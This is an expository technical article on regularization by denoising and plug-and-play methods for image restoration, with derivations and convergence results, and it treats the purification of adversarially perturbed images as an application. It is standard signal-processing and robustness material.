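# Regularization by Denoising and the Recovery of Adversarially Perturbed Images

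## Image restoration, denoisers and adversarial examples

Regularization by denoising (RED) is a method for restoring images that uses a denoiser, a program that removes random noise from pictures, to repair other damage such as blur or missing pixels. Romano, Elad and Milanfar (2016) introduced it in *The Little Engine that Could* as an alternative to plug-and-play, an older way of reusing denoisers. Since 2023, researchers have also applied RED to images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. They treat the alteration as another kind of damage and try to undo it.

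### Inverse problems and the MAP objective

Image restoration is an inverse problem: a known process has degraded an image, and the task is to estimate the original from the result. The usual model is

y = Hx + e

where x is the clean image with its pixel values written out as one long list, H is a matrix describing what the camera or scanner did to it, e is random noise and y is the measurement. Most of the literature takes the noise to be white and Gaussian, so that each pixel receives its own independent draw from a bell curve with variance σ². Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023), in *Image Denoising*, defend the habit partly on physical grounds (many small causes tend to add up to a Gaussian) and partly because it keeps the algebra simple.

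The matrix H determines the restoration task. If H is the identity, noise is the only degradation and the task is denoising, the simplest inverse problem. If the image is blurred, each row of H averages a neighbourhood of pixels. If it is subsampled, H discards pixels, so y is shorter than x. Super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image convincingly, involves all three degradations, because the small image is a blurred, subsampled and noisy version of the large one.

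Even when H is known, inverting it does not reliably recover the image. Suppose a blur reduces the contrast of fine stripes to a hundredth of its original value. The inverse multiplies stripes of that width by a hundred, along with any noise of the same width, so noise overwhelms the sharpened picture. Subsampling is worse, because H then has no inverse. If only one pixel in sixteen is kept, the other fifteen can take any value, and every resulting image fits the measurement equally well. When noise is the only damage, H is the identity matrix, and inverting it just returns the noisy measurement y. Maximum likelihood, which picks the x that makes y most probable, also returns y, a solution Elad and colleagues call "trivial and fruitless".

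Cleaning up after the inversion helps less than one might hope. Kamilov, Bouman and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Methods for Integrating Physical and Learned Models in Computational Imaging*, enlarged pictures two-fold and four-fold with a single denoising network, which they used in two ways. Running it once on a rough inverse of the measurement gave clearly poorer results than letting the network and the measurement model correct each other over many rounds. Knowledge of H and knowledge of what images look like have to enter together, and Bayes' rule provides a way to combine them:

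P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a candidate image once the measurement is in hand. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the image that makes it largest. P(y) is the same for every candidate and drops out. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. For Gaussian noise, −log P(y | x) equals ‖Hx − y‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. If λρ(x) stands for −log P(x), the notation that Romano and colleagues use, the MAP estimate is the x that minimises

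‖Hx − y‖² / 2σ² + λρ(x)

The first part, the data term, penalises an image that would disagree with the measurement after passing through H. The second part, the regulariser or prior, penalises images unlike natural ones, and λ sets its weight. The two parts usually favour different images, and the estimate is a compromise between them.

If the only damage is noise, a crude regulariser is ρ(x) = ½‖x‖², which treats dim images as more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives x̂ = y / (1 + λσ²), which darkens the noisy image, shrinking the noise and everything else alike. The result depends heavily on ρ, which researchers wrote by hand for some forty years. Elad and colleagues list twelve families of formulas, beginning around 1970 with the one above. Later formulas favour smoothness, penalise total variation (the sum of brightness jumps between neighbouring pixels, which still allows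 a few sharp edges), or favour images that can be made from only a few building blocks. Elad and colleagues reasonably doubt that a simple formula could ever capture the richness of real images. Denoisers offered another source of knowledge about what real images look like.

### Denoisers

A denoiser is a function D that takes a noisy image x and returns an estimate of the clean image at the same size. The denoising residual, x − D(x), is the part of x that D removes.

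The simplest denoisers are linear filters, D(x) = Wx, in which each output pixel is a weighted average of input pixels. The weights in each row of W add up to 1, which preserves local brightness, as Milanfar and Delbracio (2024) explain in *Denoising*. Averaging reduces independent noise, but a fixed filter also blurs edges by averaging across them. Making the weights depend on the image helps avoid this. Non-local means, for example, compares the small patches around two pixels and sets the weight in proportion to exp(−‖difference‖² / 2α²), where α controls how strict the comparison is. In a photograph of a brick wall, it averages a pixel on the edge of one brick with pixels on the edges of other bricks, which preserves the edges.

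BM3D, one of the best classical denoisers, collects similar patches from across the image, stacks them into a three-dimensional block and transforms the block into a sum of wave patterns. Image content is concentrated in a few patterns that the patches share, while noise is spread thinly over all of them. BM3D keeps the strong shared patterns, suppresses the rest and reverses the transform.

By 2009, methods built on quite different principles were reaching nearly the same scores, and Chatterjee and Milanfar published a paper titled "Is Denoising Dead?". Neural networks settled the question by far outperforming the classical methods. Elad and colleagues describe training a network by adding Gaussian noise of known strength to many clean images and adjusting the network until its output is as close as possible to the clean original, typically in squared error. Nobody writes down a prior. The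 best possible answer under squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability, so these networks sometimes return slightly soft pictures. They are trained only on natural images with Gaussian noise, which matters a good deal when the disturbance comes from another source.

Almost no combinations of pixel values look like photographs. Denoising can be understood geometrically by assuming that natural images lie near a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. Romano and colleagues observe that a blurred or shrunken photograph probably still lies on the surface, whereas additive noise moves an image off it, with high probability at a right angle, because the surface extends in relatively few directions and a random step rarely runs along it. Denoising is then roughly a projection onto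 the nearest natural image. Milanfar and Delbracio add that for small noise the projection is onto the surface's local tangent. If the assumption holds, it explains why a denoiser should help against damage other than noise, since it can move any half-finished restoration towards the natural images. Plug-and-play does this by running an optimisation algorithm with a denoiser in place of its prior step, and RED by building the regulariser from the denoising residual.

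### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image x_adv = x + δ, where the perturbation δ is too small to change what the picture shows but large enough to change the classifier's answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful attack as one where the highest-scoring class for x + δ differs from the correct label and δ belongs to an agreed set of allowed perturbations.

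That set is normally defined by a budget, or limit, on the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the ℓ2 budget is tighter overall, though it allows an attacker to concentrate the change on a few pixels.

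Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats the step x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)). Each step shifts every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the classifier's loss L, and Π then clips the result back into the perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts PGD from a random point near the clean image and, in its hardest CIFAR-10 test, runs it for twenty steps.

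Clean accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a normally trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues point out that checking every allowed δ is generally infeasible, so a robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on accuracy against all allowed δ, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

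Adversarial perturbations are small by the standards of image restoration. Elad and colleagues compare twenty denoisers at a noise level of 25 on the 255-step scale, about three times the most that the ℓ∞ budget permits. The perturbation δ is dangerous because of its direction. In a linear classifier, only the component of a disturbance along the weight vector changes the score. An attacker points all of δ that way, while a random disturbance in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any one direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the label, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image. They extended the result to decision boundaries with small curvature and found that deep networks follow it closely. Franceschi (2018),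 in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, reports the same scaling for those two kinds of noise.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who may choose δ freely, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is one per cent of d. A defensive filter that erased everything outside such a subspace would therefore force the attacker to use a perturbation only ten times as long. Unlike this filter, a real denoiser preserves the directions in which natural images vary, and a classifier may well be sensitive to exactly those directions.

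### Adversarial training and purification

One response is to change the classifier. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images while it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers,

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, label) ]

in which the inner maximum is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum adjusts the network's parameters θ to withstand it. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.3% and accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 45.8%. The leaderboard gives 44.04% for their model under the later AutoAttack, so the original claim has held up well. Its top entry, an adversarially trained network from 2024 that drew on 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

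A purifier tries to remove any adversarial perturbation from an input image before passing it to the unchanged classifier. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) note that adversarial training takes more computation than normal training and mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training. Purification requires no knowledge of the attack or the classifier, so people can add a purifier to an existing system. But they acknowledge that earlier purifiers usually did worse than adversarial training, particularly against adaptive attacks, which target the purifier and classifier together.

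Adversarial training and purification are hard to compare fairly. RobustBench excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input, because Croce and colleagues found that these often make attacks harder to compute without making the classifier much more robust. Many purifiers do one or the other, and RED-style restoration is itself an optimisation loop. Outside the leaderboard, rankings depend on the attack. The purifier in *NADD* (2026) trails adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under PGD but beats it under AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a randomised classifier of a third kind, but it uses a version of AutoAttack adapted to random defences, so the figure is not comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%.

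Purification with a denoiser also assumes that the adversarial signal can be treated as noise, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) states explicitly. This is somewhat plausible, because the perturbation is small and denoisers routinely remove much stronger disturbances. But denoisers are trained on independent random noise, which has no preferred direction, while δ points where the classifier is weakest, so they may not remove it. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can also search for a δ that it leaves in place.

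## Plug-and-play: a denoiser in place of the prior's optimisation step

Denoisers improved quickly in the 2000s, but people who reconstructed images from scanners and microscopes had trouble using them. Their software contained detailed models of H and comparatively simple priors, while many of the new denoisers were programs with no formula for ρ. Danielyan and colleagues had adapted BM3D to deblurring, but their approach did not carry over directly to other kinds of damage. Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg (2013), in *Plug-and-Play Priors for Model Based Reconstruction*, proposed a general way to combine denoisers with models of H. Their method, plug-and-play (PnP), uses optimisation algorithms that handle the data term and the regulariser in separate steps.

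### Splitting the variable

The MAP estimate minimises ℓ(x) + λρ(x), where ℓ(x) = ‖Hx − y‖² / 2σ² is the data term. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gives each part its own copy of the image and requires the copies to agree:

minimise ℓ(x) + λρ(v) subject to x = v

It then moves the constraint into the objective, which becomes the augmented Lagrangian:

ℓ(x) + λρ(v) + (β/2)‖x − v + u‖² − (β/2)‖u‖²

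The penalty parameter β sets the cost of a disagreement between the copies. The extra variable u has the size of an image and keeps a running total of x − v. ADMM repeats three updates, each of which changes one variable and holds the other two fixed:

x ← the minimiser of ℓ(x) + (β/2)‖x − (v − u)‖²

v ← the minimiser of λρ(v) + (β/2)‖v − (x + u)‖²

u ← u + x − v

The x-update involves the measurement but not the prior. Setting its derivative to zero gives a linear system,

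(HᵀH/σ² + βI) x = Hᵀy/σ² + β(v − u)

which has a unique solution even when H has no inverse, because β adds a positive amount to every entry on the diagonal. If H only discards pixels, each missing pixel takes its value from v − u, and each surviving pixel becomes a weighted average of its measured value and its value in v − u.

The v-update involves the prior but not the measurement. Dividing it by λ and writing z for x + u turns it into

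v ← the minimiser of ‖v − z‖² / 2s² + ρ(v), with s² = λ/β

This is the MAP objective for a picture z whose only damage is Gaussian noise of variance s². The v-update is therefore a denoising problem, whatever H was in the original task. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues concluded that any program for removing Gaussian noise could do the job, and replaced the minimisation with

v ← D(x + u)

where D is set to the noise level s = √(λ/β). (If λ counts as part of the prior that the denoiser embodies, the variance is 1/β instead. Romano and colleagues use both conventions.) This s belongs to the algorithm and need not equal σ, the noise level of the camera. A heavier prior weight λ calls for stronger denoising, and a larger β for weaker denoising.

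Venkatakrishnan and colleagues simulated a scan of a standard 64 × 64 test picture from 141 angles, covering 140 degrees instead of the full 180. They combined the same scanner model with six priors. On the 255-step brightness scale, the root-mean-square error was 3.55 with total variation and 2.46 with BM3D. Two other patch-based denoisers, K-SVD and PLOW, reached 2.13 and 2.35. The lowest error, 1.20, came from a prior with the picture's six grey levels built in. BM3D and PLOW worked without adaptation, although neither comes from an optimisation problem. With β = 1/20 and λ = 1.39, BM3D removed noise of level s = √27.8, or about 5 brightness steps, in every round. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues chose each λ to minimise the error against the known original, which nobody can do with a real scan. They did not prove convergence, relying instead on the observation that all six runs stabilised.

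### The proximal-gradient version

Both the x-update and the v-update are proximal operators. The proximal operator of a function h looks for a point that makes h small without moving far from a given z:

prox_h(z) = the minimiser of h(x) + ½‖x − z‖²

Many optimisation algorithms use proximal operators, and each has a plug-and-play version. The simplest is proximal gradient descent, which takes an ordinary downhill step on the data term and then applies the proximal operator of the regulariser. With a denoiser in the second place, the whole algorithm is one line:

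x ← D(x − γ∇ℓ(x)), where ∇ℓ(x) = Hᵀ(Hx − y)/σ²

Here γ is the step size, and the implied noise level is √(γλ). For deblurring, each iteration blurs the current estimate, compares it with the measurement, applies Hᵀ to the difference to correct the estimate, and denoises the result. This avoids solving a linear system, which matters when H is large and hard to work with. Kamilov and colleagues note that ADMM tends to converge quickly in practice, and that the Fourier transform solves its linear system efficiently when H is a blur. FISTA, a popular accelerated version of proximal gradient descent, adds momentum by mixing successive denoised images.

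### An implicit prior and an equilibrium

In the derivation, D stood for the minimiser of an expression containing ρ. Once an arbitrary denoiser replaces it, ρ no longer appears in the algorithm. The denoiser still favours some images over others, so it is called an implicit prior, but many denoisers do not correspond to any penalty ρ. A smooth denoiser can be the proximal operator of a penalty only if its Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel, is symmetric. Kamilov and colleagues report that the Jacobians of BM3D and DnCNN, a widely used denoising network, are asymmetric when checked numerically. With either of them, PnP does not minimise any objective of the form ℓ + λρ.

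Its possible end points nevertheless have a clear description. Suppose the ADMM version has stopped moving. The u-update then gives x = v, so the v-update reads x = D(x + u). Setting the derivative in the x-update to zero gives u = −∇ℓ(x)/β. Together these yield

x = D(x − ∇ℓ(x)/β)

This is also the fixed-point condition for the proximal-gradient version when γ = 1/β. Kamilov and colleagues describe such a point as an equilibrium. The data step adds u to the image and the denoiser removes the same u, so the image stops changing.

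In pure denoising, H is the identity and −∇ℓ(x) is (y − x)/σ². Choosing β = 1/σ² then makes u equal to y − x, and the equilibrium condition becomes x = D(y), so the iterations only reproduce a single pass of the denoiser over the measurement. An attacked image x_adv = x + δ fits the same case, because it has not been blurred or subsampled. Plug-and-play can improve on a single pass here only by changing the balance between D and the data term, or by using a data term that describes δ better than Gaussian noise does.

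The equilibrium condition also contains β. With a true convex penalty, changing β changes the strength of the proximal operator to match, so the minimiser of ℓ + λρ stays the same. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe β as generally affecting only the speed of convergence. The strength of a fixed black-box denoiser does not change with β, so a different β usually produces a different image.

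### When the iterations converge

PnP could oscillate or diverge, so it may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Classical ADMM theory does not guarantee convergence here, because it assumes a convex ρ.

The earliest guarantee restored that assumption for denoisers that have a symmetric Jacobian and are non-expansive, meaning that D(x) and D(z) are never further apart than x and z. Chan, Wang and Elgendy (2016), in *Plug-and-Play ADMM for Image Restoration*, credit it to Sreehari, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Plug-and-Play Priors for Bright Field Electron Tomography and Sparse Interpolation*. Under these conditions, a theorem of Moreau ensures that a penalty exists, so PnP minimises an actual objective. Few good denoisers meet both conditions. Chan and colleagues constructed a pair of inputs that non-local means moves further apart. This can happen because the filter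 adapts its weights to the image, so two similar inputs can receive quite different weights.

Chan and colleagues asked for less. They call a denoiser bounded if

‖D(x) − x‖² / n ≤ C s²

for every image x of n pixels and some constant C, so that D changes the image less and less as its noise setting s goes to zero. They also let β grow during the run. Under a further mild condition on the data term, they proved that the iterations converge to a fixed point. The reason is almost mechanical. As β grows, s = √(λ/β) shrinks and the denoiser approaches the identity, while the x-update becomes reluctant to leave v − u. If β grows by a constant factor each round, the movements shrink geometrically and their sum is finite. This settles the practical worry about divergence, but it is a weak form of success, since the algorithm comes to rest partly because both of its steps have lost their force. A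 schedule that raises β too fast would also converge, to a poor picture.

The algorithm that Chan and colleagues recommend raises β only in rounds where progress has been slow. Gavaskar and Chaudhury (2019), in *On the Proof of Fixed-Point Convergence for Plug-and-Play ADMM*, found that the original proof skipped the case in which slow and fast rounds alternate forever. Their deblurring and super-resolution experiments suggest that this case arises in practice. They supplied the missing argument, so the theorem holds, but they add that the boundedness condition is hard to verify mathematically even for simple denoisers.

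Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, kept β fixed and put a condition on the denoising residual R(x) = x − D(x):

‖R(x) − R(z)‖ ≤ ε‖x − z‖ for all images x and z

The smallest ε for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of the residual. They also assumed that the data term is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Let L be its largest curvature. In the proximal-gradient version with step size γ, the data step multiplies the distance between any two images by at most max(|1 − γμ|, |1 − γL|), and the denoiser multiplies it by at most 1 + ε. If the product of these two factors is below 1, each round brings any two starting points closer together, and all of them converge to the same equilibrium. A suitable γ exists when ε < 2μ/(L − μ).

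This condition is hard to meet for many tasks. If a blur leaves broad areas unchanged but cuts the contrast of fine stripes to a hundredth, μ is a ten-thousandth of L, because curvature depends on the square of the contrast, and ε must be below about 0.0002. But a denoiser that removed a disturbance n completely would satisfy D(x + n) = D(x), so its residual would change by all of n and ε would be at least 1. Good denoisers come fairly close to this. The ADMM version allows any ε below 1, provided that β is less than (1 + ε − 2ε²)μ/ε, which is about 0.31μ at ε = 0.9. When H discards pixels, μ is zero and neither theorem applies, as Ryu and colleagues acknowledge for compressed sensing, sparse interpolation and super-resolution.

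Ryu and colleagues also measured ε along actual runs and found that BM3D violates the condition ε < 1. For neural networks, they tried to enforce the condition during training. The usual technique, spectral normalisation, rescales each layer so that it cannot stretch its input, but its shortcut for convolutional layers underestimates the stretching. In a four-layer network trained this way, the layers still stretched their inputs by factors of up to 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, so the bound on the whole network's stretching was about 33 instead of 1. Ryu and colleagues instead computed the stretching of the convolution itself, which reduced the measured ε but lengthened the training of DnCNN from 4.1 to 5.2 hours.

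Convergence does not indicate how good the result is, as Ryu and colleagues point out, and their comparison on photon noise illustrates this. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels (dB), on which higher is better and a gain of 3 dB corresponds to halving the squared error. Their small network, trained with the corrected normalisation, reached 22.73 dB in the proximal-gradient version but only 18.79 dB in ADMM. DnCNN reached 22.22 and 23.59 dB respectively. The two algorithms share their equilibria only at equal step sizes, and the comparison used 0.0125 for one and 0.1 for the other, so step size may explain part of these gaps.

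### Guarantees from the network's design

Later work has mostly tried to replace conditions on the denoiser that nobody can check. The common practice, described in *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025), is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the Jacobian of the residual stretches some direction too much. The finished network may still exceed the limit, because training only estimates the worst direction and the penalty's weight is tunable. In *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers*, Pritchard and Parhi (2026) object to this whole line of work because computing the Lipschitz constant of even a two-layer network is NP-hard, which leaves little hope of controlling it exactly in a deep one.

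They build the condition into the architecture instead, extending an earlier design called learned proximal networks. They start with a network ψ that maps an image to a single number. Non-negative weights between its layers and convex, non-decreasing activation functions make ψ convex in the image. The denoiser is the gradient of ψ plus a quadratic term. By a classical result, the gradient of a convex function is the proximal operator of some penalty, so a penalty exists for this denoiser although nobody writes it out. Proximal gradient descent with a step size below 1/L then never increases the objective, and under a technical condition that standard networks satisfy, the images converge to a point where the objective's gradient is zero. The data term need not be strongly convex, so the theorem covers subsampled measurements that Ryu and colleagues had to exclude.

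The guarantee does not depend on training, so it holds even for a network with random weights. Pritchard and Parhi acknowledge that convergence does not ensure good images. In their X-ray tomography experiments, the images eventually deteriorated with more iterations, and they show the basic version after only 10 iterations, compared with 100 for magnetic resonance imaging. They do not know whether the learned prior, its training or the scanner model is responsible. Convex networks are also limited in the functions they can represent, so requiring an exact penalty may weaken denoising. The choice today is still largely between a strong denoiser whose convergence conditions cannot be checked and a more restricted one with a proof of convergence.

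### Compressive sensing with a denoiser

Liu, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery Analysis for Plug-and-Play Priors using the Restricted Eigenvalue Condition*, studied a task that strong convexity rules out. In compressive sensing, H replaces the image with a much smaller set of random weighted sums of its pixels. Infinitely many arrays of pixels fit such a measurement, but two natural images will rarely produce the same one. Liu and colleagues therefore required only that

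‖Hx − Hz‖² ≥ μ‖x − z‖²

for images x and z that the denoiser can output. If, in addition, the residual's Lipschitz constant is small enough, the measurement is free of noise and D leaves the true image unchanged, they proved that the proximal-gradient version converges to the true image itself. Otherwise the error bound grows with the measurement noise and with the distance from the true image to the nearest image that D leaves unchanged. This goes beyond the convergence theorems, which never mention the true image. The condition on H is hard to verify for a particular H, as they concede.

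The experiment divided pictures into patches of 33 × 33 pixels and measured each patch with random sums of its pixels. At a sampling rate of 10%, this gives about 109 numbers for 1,089 pixels. The denoiser was a DnCNN with a constrained residual, trained on ordinary photographs with Gaussian noise. The experiment compared it with total variation and with ISTA-Net+, a network trained specifically for compressive sensing. The table gives average PSNR in dB on two standard test sets, Set11 and BSD68.

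| Method | Set11, 10% | Set11, 30% | Set11, 50% | BSD68, 10% | BSD68, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 24.47 | 30.21 | 34.27 | 24.56 | 31.98 |
| ISTA-Net+ | 26.64 | 33.82 | 38.07 | 25.33 | 34.01 |
| PnP, Gaussian denoiser | 27.76 | 35.06 | 39.21 | 25.06 | 34.35 |
| RED, Gaussian denoiser | 27.70 | 35.01 | 39.26 | 24.97 | 34.39 |
| PnP, artifact remover | 28.98 | 35.53 | 39.29 | 26.46 | 34.92 |

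A denoiser trained without compressive measurements beat the specialised network on Set11 by more than 1 dB at every rate, although it lost narrowly on BSD68 at 10%. The comparison slightly favours PnP and RED because Liu and colleagues trained denoisers for a range of noise levels and reported whichever gave the best PSNR in each experiment, a choice that requires the original image. The measurements also contained no noise.

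In the last row, Liu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian denoiser with a network of the same design, trained to remove the errors that appear between PnP rounds. The gain is largest at 10%, where the reconstruction depends most on the prior. Chan and colleagues had already warned that the disturbance in x + u is not really Gaussian, and that s is best treated as a parameter that controls the amount of denoising. A Gaussian denoiser evidently still works on other disturbances, though less well than a network trained on the ones that occur. However, such a network has to be retrained for each new H, so the method is no longer modular.

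### The complaints that led to RED

Romano and colleagues admired plug-and-play but listed three objections to it in 2016. The most basic is that it has no objective function, so a user cannot tell whether a round has improved the picture or what problem the final picture solves. The equilibrium condition only partly specifies that problem, because it describes a balance but gives no reason to prefer the picture at which the balance occurs.

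They also found the method difficult to tune. It nominally has only two parameters, λ and β, but both affect the denoiser's noise level √(λ/β), and β also controls how closely the two copies of the image must agree. A fixed β gave disappointing results. The usual remedy was to start with a small β, which smooths aggressively, and raise it over the rounds, but they found choosing the rate of increase cumbersome, especially because u keeps changing the image the denoiser receives.

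Their remaining complaint was that PnP was tied to ADMM and offered no easy way to swap in another algorithm. This complaint has held up least well, since PnP versions of proximal gradient descent, FISTA and other proximal algorithms are now routine. But all of these versions still use the denoiser in place of a proximal operator, and there may be no penalty that the operator corresponds to. RED starts from an explicit penalty built from the denoiser and leaves the choice of algorithm open.

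## Regularization by denoising: a penalty built from the denoiser

RED, which Romano and colleagues published in a journal in 2017, uses the penalty

ρ(x) = ½ xᵀ(x − D(x))

The formula multiplies each pixel of x by the same pixel of the denoising residual, adds up the products and halves the total. Restoring an image then means minimising

E(x) = ‖Hx − y‖² / 2σ² + (λ/2) xᵀ(x − D(x))

The penalty is close to zero if D barely changes x, or if what D removes is uncorrelated with x. For a clean picture plus random noise n, a denoiser that removes exactly n gives a penalty of about ½‖n‖², because n is almost uncorrelated with the picture but fully correlated with itself. The penalty therefore measures roughly how much noise D removes from the image.

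The formula grew out of an older smoothness penalty. For a denoiser that takes weighted averages, D(x) = W(x)x, with symmetric weights, the RED penalty equals

¼ Σ W_ij (x_i − x_j)²

summed over all pairs of pixels i and j, counting each pair in both orders. Earlier penalties of this kind, called Laplacian regularisers, used fixed weights between neighbours and so discouraged every edge. With the weights of non-local means, the penalty mainly discourages differences between pixels whose surroundings match, so an edge between a brick and the mortar costs little. Romano and colleagues replaced W(x)x with a general D(x), which extends the penalty to denoisers that have no explicit weights.

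### Conditions on the denoiser

Minimising E requires the gradient of ρ, which would normally involve differentiating the denoiser. Romano and colleagues avoid this by placing conditions on D. One is that D must be differentiable, so that it has a Jacobian J at every image. Non-local means meets this condition, as does TNRD (trainable nonlinear reaction diffusion), a learned denoiser they use in their experiments. BM3D and K-SVD don't, because they involve abrupt decisions, such as whether to keep a pattern, but softening these decisions slightly would make both differentiable.

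The next condition, local homogeneity, requires D(cx) = cD(x) for every c very close to 1. For example, brightening an image by one per cent and then denoising it should give the same result as denoising it and then brightening it. Every linear filter satisfies this exactly. In non-local means, brightening the image enlarges the differences between patches, which acts like a slightly stricter comparison, so the weights barely change. Romano and colleagues tested five denoisers with one per cent brightening, and the difference between the two orders had a standard deviation of at most 0.00034.

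Strong passivity requires the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, to be at most 1. Romano and colleagues estimate it without writing out J. They add a tiny disturbance h to an image x, compute D(x + h) − D(x), rescale the result to the length of h and use it as the next disturbance. After enough repetitions, the ratio of the result's length before rescaling to the length of h approximates the spectral radius. The estimate did not exceed 1 for any of the five denoisers, but the reported test covers a single photograph, and the theory needs the condition to hold for every image.

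### The gradient is the denoising residual

The penalty splits into ½xᵀx − ½xᵀD(x), and the gradient of ½xᵀx is x. Differentiability allows the product rule for the rest:

∇[xᵀD(x)] = D(x) + Jᵀx

If J is symmetric, Jᵀx equals Jx. This vector describes how the output of D changes as x becomes slightly brighter, and local homogeneity determines it:

Jx = lim [D(x + εx) − D(x)] / ε = lim [(1 + ε)D(x) − D(x)] / ε = D(x)

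where ε goes to zero. The product rule therefore gives 2D(x), and

∇ρ(x) = x − ½ · 2D(x) = x − D(x)

Computing the gradient takes one run of the denoiser and no derivatives. This derivation does not use passivity. If D may not be homogeneous, a second run on a slightly brightened image gives an estimate of Jx to use in place of D(x).

The original derivation wrote Jx directly, so it did not list symmetry of the Jacobian J as a condition. *DeepRED* (Mataev, Elad and Milanfar, 2019) added that condition, and Milanfar and Delbracio mark the step that depends on it. Many popular denoisers lack this symmetry, so *Image Modeling* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the explicit penalty is untenable in general.

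The derivation also works in reverse, from a penalty to a denoiser. A penalty that satisfies ρ(cx) = c²ρ(x) is the RED penalty of the denoiser D(x) = x − ∇ρ(x), which takes a single gradient descent step on ρ. The square of total variation satisfies this condition, but total variation itself does not, because doubling an image's contrast only doubles its total variation.

Romano and colleagues also considered the more obvious penalty ‖x − D(x)‖², which measures the size of the residual directly. For denoisers of the form W(x)x, this penalty uses the square of the Laplacian, an option they describe as more delicate and left for later work. The penalty's gradient also contains J, so it lacks the main convenience of RED.

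### Convexity

Differentiating x − D(x) again gives I − J, the matrix of second derivatives of ρ. ρ is convex if this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvalues are 1 minus those of J, and passivity keeps the eigenvalues of J from exceeding 1, so the condition holds. The least-squares data term is also convex, so their sum E is convex. An algorithm that brings the gradient of E to zero therefore finds a global minimum, whatever image it starts from.

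Romano and colleagues present this as a major advantage over plug-and-play, for which the general theorems guarantee at most a fixed point. They also argue that homogeneity is a milder condition than requiring D itself to minimise a convex objective, as the strongest plug-and-play guarantees do. But requiring symmetry as well removes most of this advantage. If J is symmetric with all its eigenvalues between 0 and 1, Moreau's theorem applies and plug-and-play also minimises an objective, though a different one from regularization by denoising.

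### A two-pixel example

Consider an image of two pixels with the measurement y = (1, 0), the data term ½‖x − y‖² and λ = 2. The denoiser is D(x) = Wx with

W = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]

so each output pixel is three quarters of the same input pixel plus one quarter of its neighbour. W is symmetric, a linear filter is homogeneous, and the eigenvalues of W are 1 and 0.5, so D meets every condition. The residual is (x₁ − x₂)/4 at one pixel and (x₂ − x₁)/4 at the other. The penalty is therefore

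ρ(x) = ½[x₁(x₁ − x₂)/4 + x₂(x₂ − x₁)/4] = (x₁ − x₂)²/8

Setting the gradient of the objective, x − y + 2(x − Wx), to zero gives two equations:

x₁ − 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 0

x₂ + (x₂ − x₁)/2 = 0

Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ = 1, and subtracting them gives x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, so the restored image is (0.75, 0.25). The objective falls from 0.25 at y to 0.125. The restoration halves the contrast between the pixels and leaves their average brightness unchanged.

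The same calculation works for any linear denoiser with a symmetric W. Such a matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, patterns that W only rescales, and every image is a sum of these patterns. Suppose that y contains an amount b of a pattern with eigenvalue μ, and that the restored image contains an amount a. The denoiser multiplies this pattern by μ, so the gradient condition for it is

a − b + λ(1 − μ)a = 0, which gives a = b / (1 + λ(1 − μ))

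In the example, the average has μ = 1 and a shrink factor of 1, while the difference between the pixels has μ = 0.5 and a shrink factor of ½. A pattern that D leaves unchanged keeps its full strength for any λ. A pattern that D removes completely (μ = 0) keeps 1/(1 + λ) of its strength, or a third at λ = 2, so RED shrinks such patterns less than a single pass of the denoiser does.

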